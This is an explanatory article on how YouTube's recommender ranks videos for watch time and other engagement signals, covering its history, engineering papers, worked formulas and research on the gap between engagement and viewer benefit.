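# How video platforms optimise recommendations for engagement, and what this does to viewers and creators

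## How a video platform chooses what each viewer sees

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks videos for each viewer. YouTube and TikTok both depend on one because their catalogues are too large to browse by hand. The research firm Omdia counted 29 billion videos on YouTube in December 2025, ICTbusiness reported, and found that the least-watched 99% make up 9% of viewing time. A new upload's chance of joining the most-watched 1% depends a good deal on whether the system recommends it.

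Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, said in a May 2026 interview published by Alphabet that YouTube has 2 billion viewers a day (*Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube*, 2026). Viewers watch more than a billion hours a day on television screens alone. In 2018, Quartz reported a daily total of one billion hours across all devices. The agency Digital i measured average daily viewing of 99.1 minutes across 20 countries in 2025, up from 87.2 the year before and ahead of Netflix, according to Sharecast News (2026). In the United States, YouTube accounted for a record 15.8% of all television viewing in August 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *YouTube ad revenue gains 9% to $11.2bn, its slowest growth of 2026*.

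### Where recommendations appear

A viewer who opens YouTube sees the home page, a grid of titles and thumbnails picked by the recommender. While a video plays, a list of suggestions appears beside or below it under the label "up next", and if autoplay is on, another video starts when the current one ends. YouTube's *Recommendations* page names the home page and the "up next" list as the two main places where the system operates. A third is the endless feed of short vertical videos, which YouTube calls Shorts and which TikTok made its main screen. In this feed, a video starts without the viewer picking it from a set of thumbnails, and the viewer either keeps watching or swipes to the next. Shorts get 200 billion views a day, Mohan wrote in YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026).

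On the home page, the software has to use the viewer's past behaviour to infer what they want to watch. In search, by contrast, the viewer types in what they want, and the subscriptions feed shows uploads from channels they have chosen to follow.

In practice, recommendations overlap with search and subscriptions. Software also ranks search results, and *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from Kyrgyzstan, counts them as a source of recommendations alongside the home page, autoplay and the sidebar. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land that people watch their subscribed channels most often through the suggested list next to a playing video. The subscriptions feed is quite small by comparison, so subscribing to a channel mostly gives the recommendation system one more signal.

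### Impressions, clicks and what they stand for

A viewer with a dripping kitchen tap might look up plumbing one day and open YouTube on a phone the next. The home page shows ten thumbnails, including one for a video on fixing a dripping tap. Each showing of a title and thumbnail is an impression, so the platform logs ten impressions. If the viewer chooses the plumbing video, the platform logs a click. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, in this case 10%. Beaupré put the rate among a channel's own subscribers at about 10% at most. If the viewer watches six of the video's nine minutes, the watch time is six minutes.

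The platform can record all of this, but not whether the tap stopped dripping, which is what the viewer cared about. Engineers therefore use a proxy, a quantity they can measure in place of the thing that matters. A model's objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune it to increase.

Clicks and watch time can both be misleading measures of a video's value to viewers. A title that promises a thirty-second miracle may attract clicks to a video that wastes viewers' time. A nine-minute video on fixing a tap, with a long preamble, collects more watch time than a two-minute one that gets to the point, though both show how to fix it. Beaupré acknowledged this problem with watch time, describing a viewer who waits for a payoff that never arrives: "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable."

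### From billions of videos to one screen

Beaupré described a system that starts work when a viewer opens the app or switches on the television. It ranks videos for that person at that moment, using their watch history, the time of day and the device. Apart from sending notifications, it does not push new videos out to an audience, as creators often imagine it does.

A video platform has very little time to choose what each viewer sees. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, explain that a single ranking model cannot evaluate a large platform's whole catalogue for every request. Platforms usually split the job instead, and Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, gave the best-known account of how YouTube did it. A candidate generation model first makes a quick, rough selection, then a ranking model scores the selected videos more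 carefully and puts them in order. In 2016 the first step narrowed millions of videos to hundreds, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), and the catalogue now contains billions.

A newer version of the first stage uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind, describes how they gave each video a short code. The code reflects what the video contains and which other videos people watch along with it, so similar videos get similar codes. The engineers then trained Gemini, Google's large language model, further on a mixture of watch histories and video descriptions written with these codes. For each request, the model receives roughly the viewer's last hundred watches, plus some facts about the viewer and the current situation. It generates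 the codes of likely next videos as a chatbot generates the next words of a sentence, and the videos matching those codes become candidates. Fewer than 5% of the generated codes match no video.

For the viewer with the tap, the candidates might include more plumbing videos, a new upload from a favourite football channel and something that people with similar histories enjoyed. YouTube also uses a pre-ranking step to reduce their number. The ranking model then predicts how this viewer would respond to each remaining video. In 2016 its target was the expected watch time per impression. Today it combines several signals, and Beaupré said their weights vary between people and even over time for the same person. Watch time may count for more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where it takes less effort to give. Gamba and colleagues point out that platforms add further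 layers for safety and content policy.

Candidate generation gets less public attention than ranking, but it limits what viewers can be shown, because the ranking model can only order the videos it receives. He et al. tested a new candidate-generation model on live traffic by adding its candidates to the pool. Compared with giving the same extra room to the best older model, this raised the click-through rate by 4.96% on Shorts and 0.76% on long videos, and their satisfaction measure by 0.39% and 0.06% respectively. These increases are small, but they affect a great many choices across an audience of this size.

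In a direct comparison in the same paper, the new model's long-video recommendations drew 42% more clicks per impression than the older model's, but 28% less watch time per view. Viewers watched a larger fraction of each video, which implies that the new picks were shorter. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the engineers care more about minutes per view or about clicks and completion. Their objective affects even this early stage, because they trained the model on videos that people had clicked and used a hand-made reward score to decide which clicks it should learn from.

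Nobody outside the company can check much of this. Gamba and colleagues note that platforms give outsiders no access to the retrieval logic or the ranking models. The public learns about these systems largely from engineering papers and from interviews like Beaupré's, in which a YouTube employee asked the questions. PPC Land observed that the answers came without supporting data.

### Viewers, creators and advertisers

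Mohan describes the business as a flywheel in which creators draw viewers, viewers draw advertisers, and part of the advertisers' money goes back to the creators. Rijo reports that YouTube earned $11.2 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, and Mohan says subscriptions now make up a third of the business. Over the four years to January 2026, YouTube paid more than $100 billion to creators, artists and media companies.

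For long videos, YouTube pays the creator 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on the video's page. It also passes on 70% of what fans pay directly, for instance through channel memberships. Advertisements on Shorts run between videos, so YouTube pools the revenue from them, sets some aside for music rights and divides the rest by each creator's share of "engaged views" in a country. Creators keep 45% of the amount allotted to them. In YouTube's example, advertisements earn £100,000 and £10,000 of it goes to music. YouTube then allots £900 to a Short with 1% of the engaged views, and its creator receives £405.

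Minutes watched matter to all of these parties, for different reasons.

- **Advertisers** need people to still be there when the advertisement comes on. A viewer who leaves a long video early never reaches the breaks in the middle. The social media company Metricool found that average viewing time per long video had fallen by 37% in a year and advertisement impressions by 51%, and it blames the second on the first, according to Tubefilter's *Are YouTube viewers treating long-form videos like Shorts?* (2026) and eMarketer's *YouTube discovery rises as shorter attention cuts ad potential*.
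- **Creators** earn from those same breaks. Watch time also helps to determine how YouTube divides the money from its paid Premium subscriptions, and it governs entry to the payment programme. From February 2027 a new applicant will need 8,000 hours of qualifying watch time within a year, or 20 million Shorts views within 90 days.
- **Viewers** pay in minutes. They come out ahead only if the time was worth it, so their interest in a higher total is much weaker than everyone else's.

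The platform's income is only loosely tied to how long people watch. YouTube reached a record share of American television viewing in the same quarter as its slowest advertising growth of 2026, and Alphabet offered no explanation. Premium subscribers pay a fixed fee however long they watch.

### How much viewing comes from recommendations

People usually say that recommendations account for 70% of watch time on YouTube. The figure comes from a single remark by Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, at the CES electronics show in Las Vegas in January 2018. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) reported it as 70%, while CBS News' *CES* (2018) reported it as "more than 75 percent". YouTube does not seem to have published an update, and writers still present the old number as current. *EmoTrack* (2026), for example, gives it in the present tense,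 although YouTube has added the Shorts feed since the remark was made.

The best recent alternative is Metricool's 2026 study of 799,718 videos from 71,177 accounts, which traced 61% of views to the Shorts feed, 11% to subscribers and 9% to search. Since the recommender fills the Shorts feed, at least 61% of views in this sample came through recommendations, and the home page and the "up next" list must account for some of the remainder. But this figure cannot confirm or replace Mohan's, because he was talking about time, and twenty seconds of a Short and two hours of a podcast each count as one view. Cassillo (2026), in *Tube Trends*, reports that Shorts took over 75% of YouTube views in 2025 but warns that they may not lead in watch time.

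Both figures also count viewing that might have happened without a recommendation. For example, a viewer who has followed a channel for years may click its latest video because the software placed it in the "up next" list, but might well have gone looking for it anyway. The share of viewing that passes through the recommender is therefore larger than the share that depends on it, and no public figure exists for the smaller share.

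### What YouTube says the system is for

On its current help pages, YouTube gives the system two goals: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The evidence listed there includes what people watch, ignore or dismiss, how long they stay, their likes and comments, their answers to surveys and the habits of similar viewers. Beaupré said that "long-term user value" shows in whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. Mohan told investors that the system takes account of satisfaction over the long term and "not just watch time in the near term". Watch time therefore still counts, but YouTube has not published how much weight it has relative to the other evidence.

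## Watch time as the target of ranking

Before March 2012, YouTube's recommendations depended mainly on how many clicks a video attracted. YouTube then made watch time the main measure, and its engineers later built a model to predict how many minutes of viewing each impression would produce. They have since added other signals and replaced most of the models, but they still have to decide what counts as a good result.

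### What ranking by clicks rewarded

In the early 2010s, YouTube users could post a video as a formal response to someone else's, and the software put such responses near the top of the suggestions beside the original. Some women realised they could reach a large audience this way and filmed brief comments on popular videos. They gave each response the original's title with "Re:" in front and chose a thumbnail that showed their cleavage. Viewers called them "reply girls". Many people clicked, found little of interest and left. Some pressed the dislike button, but the software counted a dislike as engagement, which could push the video higher. The best known of the women, Alejandra Gaitan, reportedly earned about a hundred dollars from a typical video.

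Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over YouTube's search and recommendations in 2011, described a similar problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. His team had used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views shot up. But a viewer looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then try another video or two. Each click counted as a view, so the system scored well even when the search went badly.

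YouTube's March 2012 announcement, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, compared the old method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. On 15 March, YouTube made time watched the leading signal, though clicks still counted. Views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow told Business Insider that one creator of misleading videos called to say he could no longer pay his mortgage. In October, YouTube began to rank search results by time watched as well.

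What happened to total viewing is less clear. YouTube told creators in August 2012 that time spent watching across the site had risen immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that views and total time were both down, while the average time per video had grown from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. On those averages, total time would have fallen only if views had dropped by more than 14%. Softpedia seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views, which makes its account weaker, but YouTube published no totals that would show which is right.

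### Better recommendations or more advertising

YouTube publicly explained its use of watch time in terms of viewers' satisfaction, writing that more viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". People who stay with a video have probably found what the title promised, whereas a click only shows that the title attracted them.

Longer watch time also leaves room for more advertisements, as Goodrow said in the Business Insider interview. Gamba and colleagues note that both explanations can be true, although they imply different answers about whose interests the new target mainly served.

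Goodrow gives his fullest account in *Stretch* (2018), a chapter he wrote with Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive from 2014, for John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*. In September 2011, Goodrow sent the company's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He expected the change to cost money at first, because YouTube then showed advertisements only before a video began, and viewers would start fewer videos. This suggests that the aim was not to raise revenue quickly, but YouTube could still have expected to earn more in the long run, and the same chapter presents watch time as driving the kind of flywheel that Mohan describes.

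To persuade his colleagues, Goodrow invented a user who asks YouTube how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may or may not leave the viewer able to tie one. Colleagues from Google Search wanted to put the short video first, but Goodrow preferred the long one, arguing that "by definition, viewers are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video" than all of a one-minute video.

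Whether longer viewing makes people happier is a question of fact, not something true "by definition", as Goodrow claims. His own example gives a reason to doubt it, since the viewer may have an event to get to. His argument works better for entertainment, where the whole purpose is often to pass the time pleasantly, but the 2012 change applied the same measure to entertainment and to cases like his example.

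### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, prepared to announce a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. This was ten times the level at the time and about a fifth of the time the world spent watching television. Goodrow recalls that the group settled on the deadline just before Mehrotra went on stage. They thought 2015 was too soon and 2017 "sounded weird", so they chose the end of 2016. According to The Information, managers told employees that the goal would matter more than other measures, including revenue.

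Goodrow writes in *Stretch* that from then on, YouTube did nothing without measuring the effect on watch time. But it did accept some losses. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks the policy had reduced watch time by half a percent, but YouTube kept it, and by three months watch time had recovered and risen.

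Wojcicki inherited the goal in 2014 and found that growth was behind schedule. She called the target "a religion at YouTube" and worried that it could do harm if nobody managed it properly. She also pointed out that total watch time is daily viewers multiplied by the average time each one watches. A billion hours could mean a billion people watching for an hour or two billion watching for half an hour, and the target treated these as equal. YouTube's research suggested that new viewers offered more growth than "getting teenage boys to watch twice as much YouTube".

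Goodrow had told Mehrotra he would resign if they missed the deadline. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, which summarises Doerr's book, says the team made 150 small changes in 2016, each raising watch time by about 0.2%. If those gains compounded, they would total about 35%. YouTube reached the goal in October, two months early, and announced it the following February in *You know what's cool?* (2017).

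The goal came up again on 23 February 2026, when Goodrow testified in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman, Kaley G.M., had sued YouTube and Meta, claiming that their products had damaged her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury internal documents that prioritised engagement, and he noted that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," Goodrow replied, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). He said the design aimed to give people the most value, and that endless scrolling would be a failure of the recommendations. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that he defended the billion-hour target as a measure of value to users.

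The testimony is hard to reconcile with the 2011 email. For four years the company's chief target was a quantity of time, and Goodrow was responsible for reaching it. Calling that target a measure of value repeats the assumption behind the bow-tie example. Goodrow can point out that the email began "All other things being equal", that YouTube gave up watch time to demote the tabloid videos, and that he was speaking in 2026 about a system that has changed since the email.

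### How to predict minutes

To rank by watch time, the software must estimate how many minutes the viewer will watch each candidate video if the home page shows it. Most impressions lead to no click and therefore to zero minutes, while a few lead to long views. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) made this estimate by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event such as a click.

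In ordinary logistic regression, the model computes a score *x* from what it knows about the viewer and the video, then converts it into a probability *p* of a click. The odds are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click, and they equal e to the power *x*. If 50 out of 1,000 impressions lead to a click, the odds are 50/950, or about 0.053.

The YouTube version gives each clicked impression a weight equal to the time the viewer watched. Each unclicked impression has a weight of one. Take a group of *N* impressions that look identical to the model, of which *k* led to clicks, and let ΣT be the total minutes watched. Training looks for the value of *p* that minimises the error

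−[ΣT · log *p* + (*N* − *k*) · log(1 − *p*)]

At the minimum, the slope of this expression is zero, so ΣT/*p* equals (*N* − *k*)/(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives the odds:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = ΣT/(*N* − *k*)

The engineers want the average watch time per impression, ΣT/*N*. The odds differ from this average only in leaving the clicked impressions out of the denominator. Suppose 1,000 impressions produce 50 clicks and 200 minutes of viewing. The odds are 200/950, or 0.211, while the true average is 200/1,000, or 0.200 minutes. The estimate is about 5% too high, which is close to the click rate. When clicks are rare, the odds therefore approximate expected watch time, and the software computes them as e to the power *x*.

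Changing the target from clicks to watch time can change which video ranks higher. For example, if video A gets more clicks than video B but its viewers soon leave, B can rank higher because its viewers stay longer.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 10% | 4% |
| Average minutes per click | 2 | 8 |
| Minutes per 1,000 impressions | 200 | 320 |
| True minutes per impression | 0.200 | 0.320 |
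| Odds the model learns | 0.222 | 0.333 |

Ranking by clicks puts A first, and ranking by watch time puts B first. The approximate estimate is 11% too high for A and 4% too high for B, because the error grows with the click rate. This doesn't change the order here, but when two videos are close, it could put one with many clicks ahead of one that would bring slightly more viewing.

Covington, Adams and Sargin tested their ranking model on pairs of impressions from the same page, one clicked and one not. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the minutes watched on the clicked video as an error. When they trained the same model without the watch-time weights, this error rose by 4.1%. Because the test measures error in minutes, it shows that the weights help to predict watch time, but not whether watch time is the right thing to predict. They acknowledge that engineers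 "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction", and say that the team kept adjusting the final objective through A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions.

### Long videos and videos that start by themselves

Video B might win just because it is longer. Nobody can watch a one-minute video for eight minutes without replaying it. In 2012, YouTube told creators that padding a video would not necessarily help, since viewers may give up if it drags. It also said that shortening a video to raise the percentage watched would not help, because YouTube was aiming for longer viewing sessions.

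The best evidence of a bias towards length comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) found that watch time rises with a video's length in a sample of more than 20 billion records. Over 11 months, the app's impressions also shifted steadily towards longer videos. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which longer videos collect more minutes, so the recommender shows them more often, and they then fill more of the data that trains the next model. Weighting examples by watch time makes this worse, since long views count for more in training. The study does not show how strong the effect was on YouTube.

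Zhan and colleagues correct for video length by grouping videos of similar duration and replacing the minutes watched with the viewer's rank within the group. Suppose one person watches 28 seconds of a 30-second clip and another watches six minutes of a ten-minute video, and each stays longer than 80% of viewers do for videos of that length. Both views get the label 0.8, so the model treats them as signs of equal interest. For a new recommendation, the model predicts a rank and converts it back into minutes using the watch times in that video's group.

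Because of this last step, the longer of two equally interesting videos still gets the higher prediction. The researchers intended this, because people spend more time on longer videos. Their method removes a distortion in how the model learns about interest, but a platform that ranks by predicted minutes will still favour longer videos. To remove that preference too, it would have to change the objective.

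Videos in Shorts and TikTok's feed start without a click, which creates a different problem. If every impression counts as a view, *N* − *k* is zero and the formula for the odds fails. *SWaT* (2024) and *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) both reject the 2016 method for such feeds. *SWaT* describes alternatives, including a series of yes-or-no predictions, such as whether the viewer will stay past five seconds, then past ten. Other methods estimate the whole range of likely watch times. That suits a feed where many people swipe away immediately and others watch to the end, because few viewers may watch for close to the average time.

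### Several objectives and several videos ahead

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes a YouTube ranking model that predicts more than the expected watch time from a single impression. The model makes several predictions at once, some about engagement, such as clicks and time spent watching, and others about satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. It multiplies these predictions together to get one score, with weights that engineers set by hand.

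Those weights can decide which video ranks first. For example, video A might earn ten likes per 1,000 impressions and video B four, while B earns about 1.6 times as many minutes of watch time per impression. Each video's score is its minutes per impression multiplied by its like rate raised to a power, which serves as the weight on likes. B ranks first at a weight of zero, where only minutes count, and A ranks well ahead at a weight of one. The order flips at a weight of about 0.51, although the viewers, the videos and the accuracy of the predictions stay the same.

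In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) looked further ahead in time by applying a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE to candidate generation. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the most reward over a whole sequence of steps. Here, each recommendation is an action, and the viewer's response supplies the reward.

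The model scores a recommendation by adding the immediate reward to the rewards that follow, each multiplied by a discount that shrinks with every step. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and the discount is 0.9. An eight-minute video after which the viewer leaves is worth 8. A three-minute video that leads to two five-minute ones is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5, or 11.55. The model therefore picks the three-minute video, whereas one that counted only the next view would pick the eight-minute one. YouTube had announced this aim in 2012, when it said that suggestions should increase viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Rewarding later viewing may also give a system an incentive to change what viewers want.

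The training data came from older recommenders, which had shown some videos far more often than others. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to choices that the new model would make more often than the older systems did. If the older systems picked a video 1% of the time in a given situation and the new model would pick it 3% of the time, that example gets three times the weight. They describe the goal as each user's "long term satisfaction", but give clicks and watch time as examples of how to measure it, so a system described as optimising for satisfaction can still be optimising for watch time.

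### The system YouTube described in 2025

The models of 2016 and 2019 are no longer current. When He and colleagues described PLUM, a system based on Google's Gemini, in October 2025, it was already choosing candidates among both long videos and Shorts in several main parts of YouTube. They compared it with an older model that had grown out of early work such as that of Chen and colleagues. The paper covers candidate generation and leaves ranking for future work, so the public knows more about how YouTube now gathers candidates than about how it ranks them.

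PLUM identifies each video by a short code called a semantic ID. Other models turn the video's content into lists of numbers, which the system combines into one. It then finds the closest match among 2,048 reference patterns and records that pattern's number as the first part of the code. Next it subtracts the pattern and matches what remains against 1,024 finer patterns, then 512, and so on. The first three rounds allow more than a billion combinations. In one test, a model using these codes had the right video among its top ten predictions 14.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% when the engineers left out information about which videos people watch together.

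To learn to recommend, the model practises predicting the code of a video that someone clicked, one part at a time. It minimises

−Σ *r*(viewer, clicked video) · log *P*(next part of the code | viewer's history and situation, code so far)

The term *r* is the hand-made reward score, which plays much the same role as minutes watched did in 2016. In the old ranking model, an eight-minute view counted eight times as much as a one-minute view. In PLUM, the reward formula determines how much a click counts. Because training is expensive, the engineers apply the reward only when selecting clicks for training, then weight the selected clicks equally. The selection uses signs of both engagement and satisfaction.

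Watch time per view is a poor measure by itself, as the direct comparison between PLUM and the older model shows. On long videos, PLUM got 42% more clicks per impression but 28% less watch time per view. If each click led to one view, watch time per impression was about 2% higher (1.42 × 0.72 ≈ 1.02). On Shorts, clicks per impression rose by 33% and watch time per view by 13%, so under the same assumption watch time per impression rose by about 50%. PLUM also recommended a wider range of videos. The number of different videos that made up 95% of its impressions was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13 times as high for Shorts.

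These ratios compare the two models' own recommendations, and the effect on YouTube as a whole was much smaller. When the engineers added PLUM's candidates to the live system, the number of engaged users rose by 0.07% for long videos and 0.28% for Shorts, and views rose by 0.80% and 0.39% respectively. The paper gives no figure for total watch time.

### The weights

YouTube still does not disclose how much weight it gives watch time. When it was changing its measures of success in 2019, it would not tell Fortune (2019) whether it had abandoned watch time, and said only that it used many metrics. At the time, critics inside and outside the company were complaining that the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. The engineering papers describe the models' structure in detail but omit the weights in the ranking score and the formula for PLUM's reward.

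Outsiders cannot easily work out the ranking weights from what YouTube recommends. A long video at the top of the home page might be there because the ranking favours watch time, or because the system predicts that this viewer will like the video and come back tomorrow. Telling which would require both the predictions and the weights, and only YouTube has them. Goodrow's statement that YouTube is "not designed to maximize time" could be true with one set of weights and misleading with another.

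## Engagement, satisfaction and what viewers want

"What viewers want" has several meanings, so people could disagree about whether YouTube's recommendations serve viewers even if it published its ranking weights. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, minutes watched, likes and return visits. Satisfaction is how viewers rate a video or the time they spent, measured by surveys or by a model that predicts survey answers. Both can differ from what viewers would choose on reflection, and from what is good for them.

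### Four things that can come apart

Jim McFadden, a software engineer at YouTube, noticed the gap between watching and enjoying after he heard a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought it was very good, but "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this", he told Reuters in a 2017 story carried by Arab News. People can also engage with things they dislike. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, who wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules get more engagement, even from people who say afterwards that they don't like them.

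Enjoyment can also differ from what people would choose on reflection. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles. They trained models to predict both answers, then recommended articles to 6,488 new participants. The models for actual preferences were more likely to recommend an article about a celebrity paternity scandal, while those for ideal preferences were more likely to recommend one with personal finance tips.

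When the two kinds of model disagreed, 52% of people chose to read the article that matched their actual preference, against 40% for the ideal one. Everyone then had to read the article they had been offered. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the articles matched to their actual preferences more (4.02 against 3.52) but felt less well off for reading them (3.20 against 3.91). It isn't obvious which score a platform should follow. Someone who unwinds with gossip after a hard day may have chosen well, and people may say that a worthy article did them good because they think it should have. Each participant read only one article, so the experiment can't show how either kind of recommendation would work over months.

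People can choose something that harms them even after careful reflection. A viewer with cancer might think hard and still prefer videos claiming that orange juice can cure it, an example of misinformation that YouTube gave in its 2021 account of its recommendations. Cunningham and colleagues describe diet videos as fine for many people but possibly dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, even if that person sincerely wants them. In such cases, someone other than the viewer has to judge what is good. YouTube uses trained evaluators and, for health topics, doctors. Their ratings train models that promote some videos and demote others, which may protect viewers but also lets the platform override their preferences.

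### The case against maximising engagement

Critics who say that engagement-driven ranking fails viewers usually rely on three premises:

1. Platforms learn what viewers want from what viewers do.
2. What viewers do often differs from what they want.
3. The harder a platform optimises for behaviour, the wider this gap becomes.

If all three hold, a platform could serve its viewers badly even if it meant well.

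Platforms learn mainly from viewers' behaviour. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most large platforms rank their feeds primarily by predicted engagement, although five of the seven at the workshop also used surveys about individual items. Defenders of this approach can point out that behaviour includes coming back to a platform, which takes an active decision. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over three months their time on Facebook fell by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. This is some evidence that people value ranked feeds. But those rankings also took account of quality, and people may return out of habit, or even compulsively, when they would rather stop.

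The evidence that engagement differs from satisfaction is strong for individual items and weaker for averages. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues analysed more than two million survey responses on a large commercial platform. The share of an item that people finished typically rose with their rating, but items with the same completion ratio received widely different ratings, so a platform that looked only at completion would misjudge many of them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with chronological order and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that this happens because clicks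 and views mostly capture quick, emotional reactions rather than considered ones.

The third premise depends on how platforms search for engagement. If a measure is only loosely tied to value, many of the highest-scoring items are likely to score well for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis in which posts with very high reach were less likely than average to strike users as "good for the world".

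Some of this may correct itself over time, because dissatisfied people leave. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking, including those against clickbait. After a month this group was more active, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. A platform that measured engagement over two years would therefore have kept the quality terms. This is a good reply to the third premise if people who get little from a platform eventually leave.

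### Two selves in one viewer

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how people can keep using a platform that gives them very little. They assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but can see only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

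In their model, each viewer has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and wants to stop once it has got what it came for. The impulsive self reacts to each video, and if the video appeals to it, the viewer goes on to the next one before the reflective self can object. Four numbers determine the outcome:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
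- *W* is the value of what the viewer could otherwise do in the time it takes to watch a video.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it gains nothing, but the viewer can leave only when a video fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each one costs *W*. The totals for a visit are:

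Videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five videos. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit to the viewer |
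|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As *p* rises, visits get longer, up to ten videos. At that point the viewer gets no net benefit from visiting, and a little more moreishness makes the viewer quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the viewer with no net benefit.

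Longer visits can also be a good sign. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.875, the viewer's real interest lasts longer. The viewer again watches eight videos, but the benefit is 8 instead of 2. The platform cannot tell these two cases apart by visit length, so both changes would pass an A/B test that measured only length.

Engagement can also be misleading when viewers aren't acting on impulse. They may stay longer because it takes longer to get what they came for, as may happen with Goodrow's ten-minute bow-tie video. If *p* stays at zero, but the value of each video falls from 2 to 1.3 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the visit doubles from five videos to ten, while the benefit falls from 5 to 3.

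Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Moreishness is not always bad, since gripping videos are often more enjoyable too. If the value of a video in the example were 2 + *p* instead of 2, the benefit would peak at a *p* of about 0.55, but engagement would keep rising until *p* reached about 0.90, where the benefit would again be zero.

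The model shows that engagement can rise while viewers benefit less, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, and someone who enjoys spending an evening idly might disagree. It also assumes that viewers can estimate what a visit is worth to them, and it leaves out any effect of past viewing on later enjoyment.

Viewers might respond by trying to train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working. This person chooses the first track, but impulse determines how long autoplay runs. If they use the service whatever it plays, the algorithm has no incentive to change. To improve the service, they have to give up some use of it by engaging less often when it plays the wrong music.

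### Asking viewers for ratings

A platform can learn more by surveying its viewers. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing viewers' ratings with the length of their visits. If ratings rise with length and then fall, the videos are probably valuable but hard to leave. Platforms could also ask how long people had wanted to stay. In the example with a *p* of 0.75, the viewer wanted five videos and watched eight, so three were unwanted. Minimising unwanted viewing would be a poor goal by itself, though, because unwanted viewing is also zero when people never visit.

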